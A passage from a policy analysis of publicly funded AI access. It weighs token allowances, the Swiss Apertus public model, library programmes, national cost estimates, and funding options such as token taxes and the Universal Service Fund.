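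While OpenAI still wants its business, a council can ask for a cap on price rises after 2028. It could also record what each agent job costs and saves, so it knows which to drop. GSA has invited other AI companies to make similar offers, and a second supplier on the same terms would probably do more to hold prices down than either precaution.

### An account that works with any provider

Frazier calls the allowance for every American the "Token Floor". A new AI Access Fund would pay for it, and the Treasury would buy in bulk from certified providers. Every certified provider would have to accept people's monthly allocations.

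The plan doesn't specify the size of the allocation, its cost or the test for certification. Measuring the allocation in tokens is also a problem, because the number of tokens in a sentence varies with the model and the language. Maria, the taqueria owner in Laredo, could use up a fixed allocation faster in Spanish than in English. A million tokens of a small model is worth much less than a million tokens of Fable. It would be simpler to put dollars in the account and let Maria choose between a lot of a cheap model and a little of an expensive one, at prices the Treasury had negotiated.

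Bulk buying also partly conflicts with free choice. Suppliers usually give their best discounts to buyers who commit to a volume, but the Treasury can't promise any company a volume if 340 million people are free to go elsewhere. The OpenAI agreement suggests this problem is manageable, since GSA got half off without a commitment. But OpenAI may have offered that discount to get a head start with 23 million public employees, and it might be less generous in a programme designed to make it easy to switch suppliers.

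Much of the protection for newsrooms and councils would come from certifying providers. At a minimum, a provider should have to keep customers' files out of training data, say how long it stores them, and let customers export their work in a format other software can read. The last rule matters because customers may be able to move their account to another provider but not the work they have done with it. After a year, a planning office may have dozens of saved instructions, a searchable archive and several small tools, all built inside one company's product. Tan and colleagues describe this lock-in among software developers, whose cheapest subscriptions work only inside the provider's own coding tool. Using the same model through independent software can cost several times as much. A public allowance that people could spend only through such tools would leave them nearly as dependent on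 the provider as a donated one would.

Portable accounts are most useful when a model suddenly becomes unavailable, as Fable did in June 2026. Users could switch to another certified model the same day, whereas a council with credits from one company could switch only to that company's other models. But agents set up for one model can behave differently on another, so a council's planner would need to test the substitute beforehand, for example by repeating ten finished jobs on it once or twice a year and comparing the results. At $50 a job, each test would cost $500 and take a few days of the planner's time.

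### What a public service costs to run

In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026), who support public AI, call Switzerland's Apertus the most advanced public AI model in the world. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre in September 2025. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers spent much of six months on the model, and some 80 others made smaller contributions. The Swiss public paid most of the cost, because the main funders listed in EPFL's *Apertus* are the supercomputing centre and the board that oversees the two universities.

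Anyone can download Apertus, and the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service, runs it free of charge for people who don't have the hardware. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* reports that the service set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip used for an hour) for the launch month, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business donated about $124,000 in credits over three months for one part of this, 24 chips in Zurich. The engineers expected those chips to serve roughly 2,500 people at once.

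That is about $41,000 a month. Forty towns with 200 employees each could probably share a system of that size for chat, at around $5 per employee a month, which is a third of ChatGPT's usual licence fee. The estimate leaves out the engineers' pay, and a few hundred agents running all day would use up the capacity much sooner than people typing questions would.

It also assumes that people use the service. Meeting notes about the Swiss service, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, list 1,534 active users across all its models but describe the number as "not very reliable". If $41,000 a month served only that many people, the cost would be about $27 per user per month, more than a basic ChatGPT subscription. A public service has to pay for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so it should start with a group of towns that have agreed to use it.

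The credits lasted longer than the engineers expected. As they ran out, the service began adding Intel-supported servers, which run smaller models on ordinary processors. That kept costs down and made room for more models, including Spain's ALIA models. But a service built as an alternative to corporate AI has therefore depended on contributions from Amazon and Intel. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* says that advertising and donated computing support free access for now, and that the service hopes for long-term funding from governments and institutions, along with paid tiers. Before entering anything sensitive, a newsroom would want to know exactly what the advertisers can see.

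Apertus suits some public work. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, though that figure counts copies rather than users, and its community manager knows of at least 70 deployments. The head of language technology at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that builds products on Apertus, thought the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. A colleague told Ibrahim that the current version still trails other open-weight models at agent tasks, which would be the most expensive to buy commercially.

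A test on a real city service suggests that a public model isn't necessarily cheaper either. The Zurich agency Liip runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city, and in August 2026 it compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model in that family. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* gives these results:

| | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
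|---|---|---|
| Average score on 20 identical questions (out of 6) | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Good answers to real users' questions | 59% | 87% |
| Relative price per token | about 4 | 1 |

The two models tied on 12 of the 20 questions. When asked who the mayor was, Luna answered correctly, while Apertus replied that the answer was not in its documents. The gap is not entirely due to the model, because Liip gave Apertus only half as much source text, to make up for its higher price, and paired it with weaker search software. But the price difference is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save money with a public model. OpenAI can spread its costs over far more customers and may also be accepting a thin margin.

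A public service could skip the training and run a company's open-weight model, such as Kimi, on its own computers. Singapore's public programme trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch but later adapted models from Google and Alibaba, according to Sanders and Schneier. Using an existing model saves tens of millions of dollars and gives users a stronger model, and nobody can withdraw a copy that the service already has. The service would still depend on companies for the next version. It wouldn't need an entirely new budget, because governments could redirect some of the money they already spend on buying AI, as Tan and colleagues suggest. The forty towns could start by pooling what they pay for licences.

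### Access through libraries

Libraries already lend things that people can't afford to buy alone. The Public AI Libraries Project, run by a small non-profit team of technologists and librarians, aims to add AI to what they lend. It offers libraries a bundle of chat, coding, image and presentation tools, which patrons can use at a shared workstation much as they use a subscription database. The project is recruiting libraries for a pilot and has not published figures on how many people use the tools or what they cost.

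Maria could use such a workstation to draft a reply to her insurer, with a librarian nearby to show her how. That would help a lot for a sole trader who has never used AI. A shared computer would not suit a reporter with leaked files or a council clerk with tax records, and nobody could leave an agent running on it overnight, because the library closes at six.

Libraries may be more useful for teaching people to use AI than for supplying access to it. IMLS's *Columbus Metropolitan Library* describes a federal grant to train 25 library employees in Ohio, each of whom will design a pilot programme and train colleagues. In New York, 125 people from the city's three public library systems met to plan how to introduce patrons to AI, according to Day of AI, which runs the programme with the city's economic development agency. Staff training was due to begin in summer 2026 and patron training in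 the autumn. Microsoft is also paying to train library workers, through the Public Library Association. As with the teachers' academy, a company that sells AI is helping to teach people which AI to use, so libraries would do well to include products from Microsoft's competitors in the lessons.

### The price of a national floor

The United States has roughly 36 million small businesses, by the Small Business Administration's count, and only about 6 million of them have any employees. The cost of a national floor depends mostly on which of these businesses get it, and on whether it covers chat or agents:

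| Who gets an account | Number | At $20 a month | At $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses with employees | 6 million | $1.4 billion a year | $14 billion a year |
| All small businesses | 36 million | $8.6 billion a year | $86 billion a year |
| Every American, as Frazier proposes | 340 million | $82 billion a year | $816 billion a year |

The lower price is for the basic plan that O'Malley found too small. The higher price would cover four of the council's $50 agent jobs a month. Each price covers only one account, so a restaurant with ten employees would have to share it or buy nine more. A government that negotiated the same half-price usage as GSA would pay less, but even half of $816 billion is far too much to spend on an experiment.

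Covering the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns at $10,000 a year each would cost $390 million, less than 5% of the cost of giving every small business a $20 account. There are also far fewer newsrooms and unions than businesses. A legislature unsure about the whole proposal could therefore start with local governments, newsrooms and unions, for which the public benefit is also easiest to argue.

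The totals are based on everyone using the full amount, which won't happen. About a quarter of US business establishments use AI. If the government bought all 36 million businesses a fixed subscription and only a quarter of them used it, about $6.5 billion of the $8.6 billion would go to unused subscriptions. If it paid only for use, as under the OpenAI agreement, the unused accounts would cost almost nothing.

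### Who would bear the cost

Raising $8.6 billion a year through general taxation would take an average of about $25 per resident, with higher earners paying more. People who never use AI would also pay, which is easier to justify when the money funds access for newspapers and councils than for shops. A legislature could also cut the funding in any annual budget, so general taxation is a weak basis for guaranteeing access.

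Frazier suggests two other sources. One is a charge on the revenue of frontier model providers above some threshold. If those companies had combined US revenue of $100 billion, they would have to pay 8.6% of it to cover every small business at $20 a month each. They would pass part of this on in higher prices, though less if smaller rivals below the threshold could undercut them.

Frazier's alternative is to redirect some of the Universal Service Fund, which spends a little over $8 billion a year on telephone and internet access. Telephone companies pay the fund a share of their revenue from interstate and international services, and most of them add the charge to customers' bills. By 2025 the rate had passed a third of that revenue, because the revenue was shrinking while the fund's costs were not. A $20 floor for every small business would cost about as much as the fund's whole budget,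 which now pays for rural networks, discounts for poor households, and connections for clinics, schools and libraries. If a large part of that money were redirected, some libraries would lose the subsidy for the internet connection that their new AI workstation needs.

Philanthropy costs the public least, since the only public expense is tax relief on donations, but the sums are small. Konwinski's $100 million for open research would pay for a $20 national floor for about four days. The $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support that OpenAI has promised cyber defenders worldwide would pay for the same floor for about six weeks. Donors are better placed to fund a trial, or a public service's first year, than a permanent entitlement.

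Taxing AI use itself is a newer idea. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage tax added to what providers bill for tokens. The customer's country would collect it, so countries with no AI industry would still get revenue. Providers below a revenue threshold would be exempt. The tax is meant to replace income tax revenue that governments may lose if AI replaces workers, not to fund access, though a legislature could spend the money on either.

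The tax would apply only to final consumption, so businesses buying AI for their work would not pay it. That protects Maria, but it also exempts the largest users. A council might well count as a final consumer, because it doesn't sell what it produces. Unless the law exempted public bodies, the council would then pay tax on the AI it used to respond to the developer's law firm, while the firm bought its tokens tax-free. The exemption also limits revenue. If ChatGPT's 50 million or so paying subscribers each spent $20 a month, a 10% tax on all those subscriptions worldwide would raise about $1.2 billion a year, a seventh of the cost of the floor for small businesses. Taxing subscribers to other services would raise more, but a consumer tax would have to be very high to fund the programme by itself.

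Collecting the tax could be difficult too. A company could report fewer tokens than it sold, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check its figures. If that failed, auditors would charge a standard rate for each type of model or, as a last resort, inspect how the company's models generate text. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods. A government that mainly wanted revenue could avoid much of this by taxing the customer's whole bill, as an ordinary sales tax does.

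A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machine would owe no tax, because nobody bills it for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest closing this gap by monitoring advanced chips, perhaps through an international register. A newsroom that bought its own machine to keep its sources secret would have good reason to object. Irwin and colleagues also warn that higher prices may push out users who can barely afford AI now, which would defeat the purpose of an access floor. Other countries that adopted the tax might face American retaliation, since the United States threatened tariffs over earlier taxes on digital services.

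Other programs would compete for the revenue. While running for Congress in New York, Alex Bores proposed an "AI dividend" partly funded by a token tax and public stakes in AI companies. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* reports that the money would go to direct payments, training for workers and oversight of AI. None of it would pay for tokens. If AI destroys many jobs, voters will probably want the direct payments first.

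General taxation looks like the most practical way to fund access for councils, newsrooms and unions, because the amounts are small and the benefits are public. A levy on the largest providers is easier to defend for small businesses, because their extra use would increase those providers' sales. Neither could realistically pay for agents for everyone at late-2026 prices.

### Training or more tokens

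The trials with small firms suggest that for many of them, a lack of skill in using AI is a bigger problem than a lack of tokens. Training also costs money, mostly for staff time. If the 200-person council sent everyone on a one-day course, it would spend $64,000 on wages at $40 an hour, before paying the trainer. That is more than its annual AI bill under the OpenAI agreement. The agreement's free webinars and courses remove the trainer's fee, which may be the smaller part of the cost.

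The council could at first train only the ten employees who run agents and the 20 colleagues who check their work, which would cost $9,600 for a day. These people can waste the most money, because one badly planned agent job costs as much as thousands of chat exchanges. They could then teach the others, as the library employees in Columbus are supposed to do. The $36,000 saved in licence fees would also pay for nearly half the time of an $80,000-a-year support officer. If the officer prevented one in three of the agent jobs from failing or going to waste, the council would save about $18,000 in tokens at the discounted price, and the planners' time saved would be worth more than that.

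A small business can't hire its own support officer, so businesses would have to share one. A tenth of the $8.6 billion national programme would provide $24 a year for each business, too little for an hour with a consultant. The same money could employ about 8,600 advisers at $100,000 each, or one for every 4,200 small businesses. If they worked only with firms that have employees, there would be one for every 700. Each adviser could then spend about two hours a year with each firm, or longer with the ones that asked for help. Trade associations and libraries would be sensible places to put the advisers, because owners already go there.

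More tokens become a better purchase than more training once people regularly run out while doing useful work. A programme that pays by use can detect this from usage totals, which are all it should collect, and never the questions people ask. It could begin with a small allowance and a larger training budget, then raise the allowance for institutions that reach their limit and can show what they produced. A newsroom might use up its allowance within a week when a large set of documents leaks, so it should also be able to draw several months' allowance at once.
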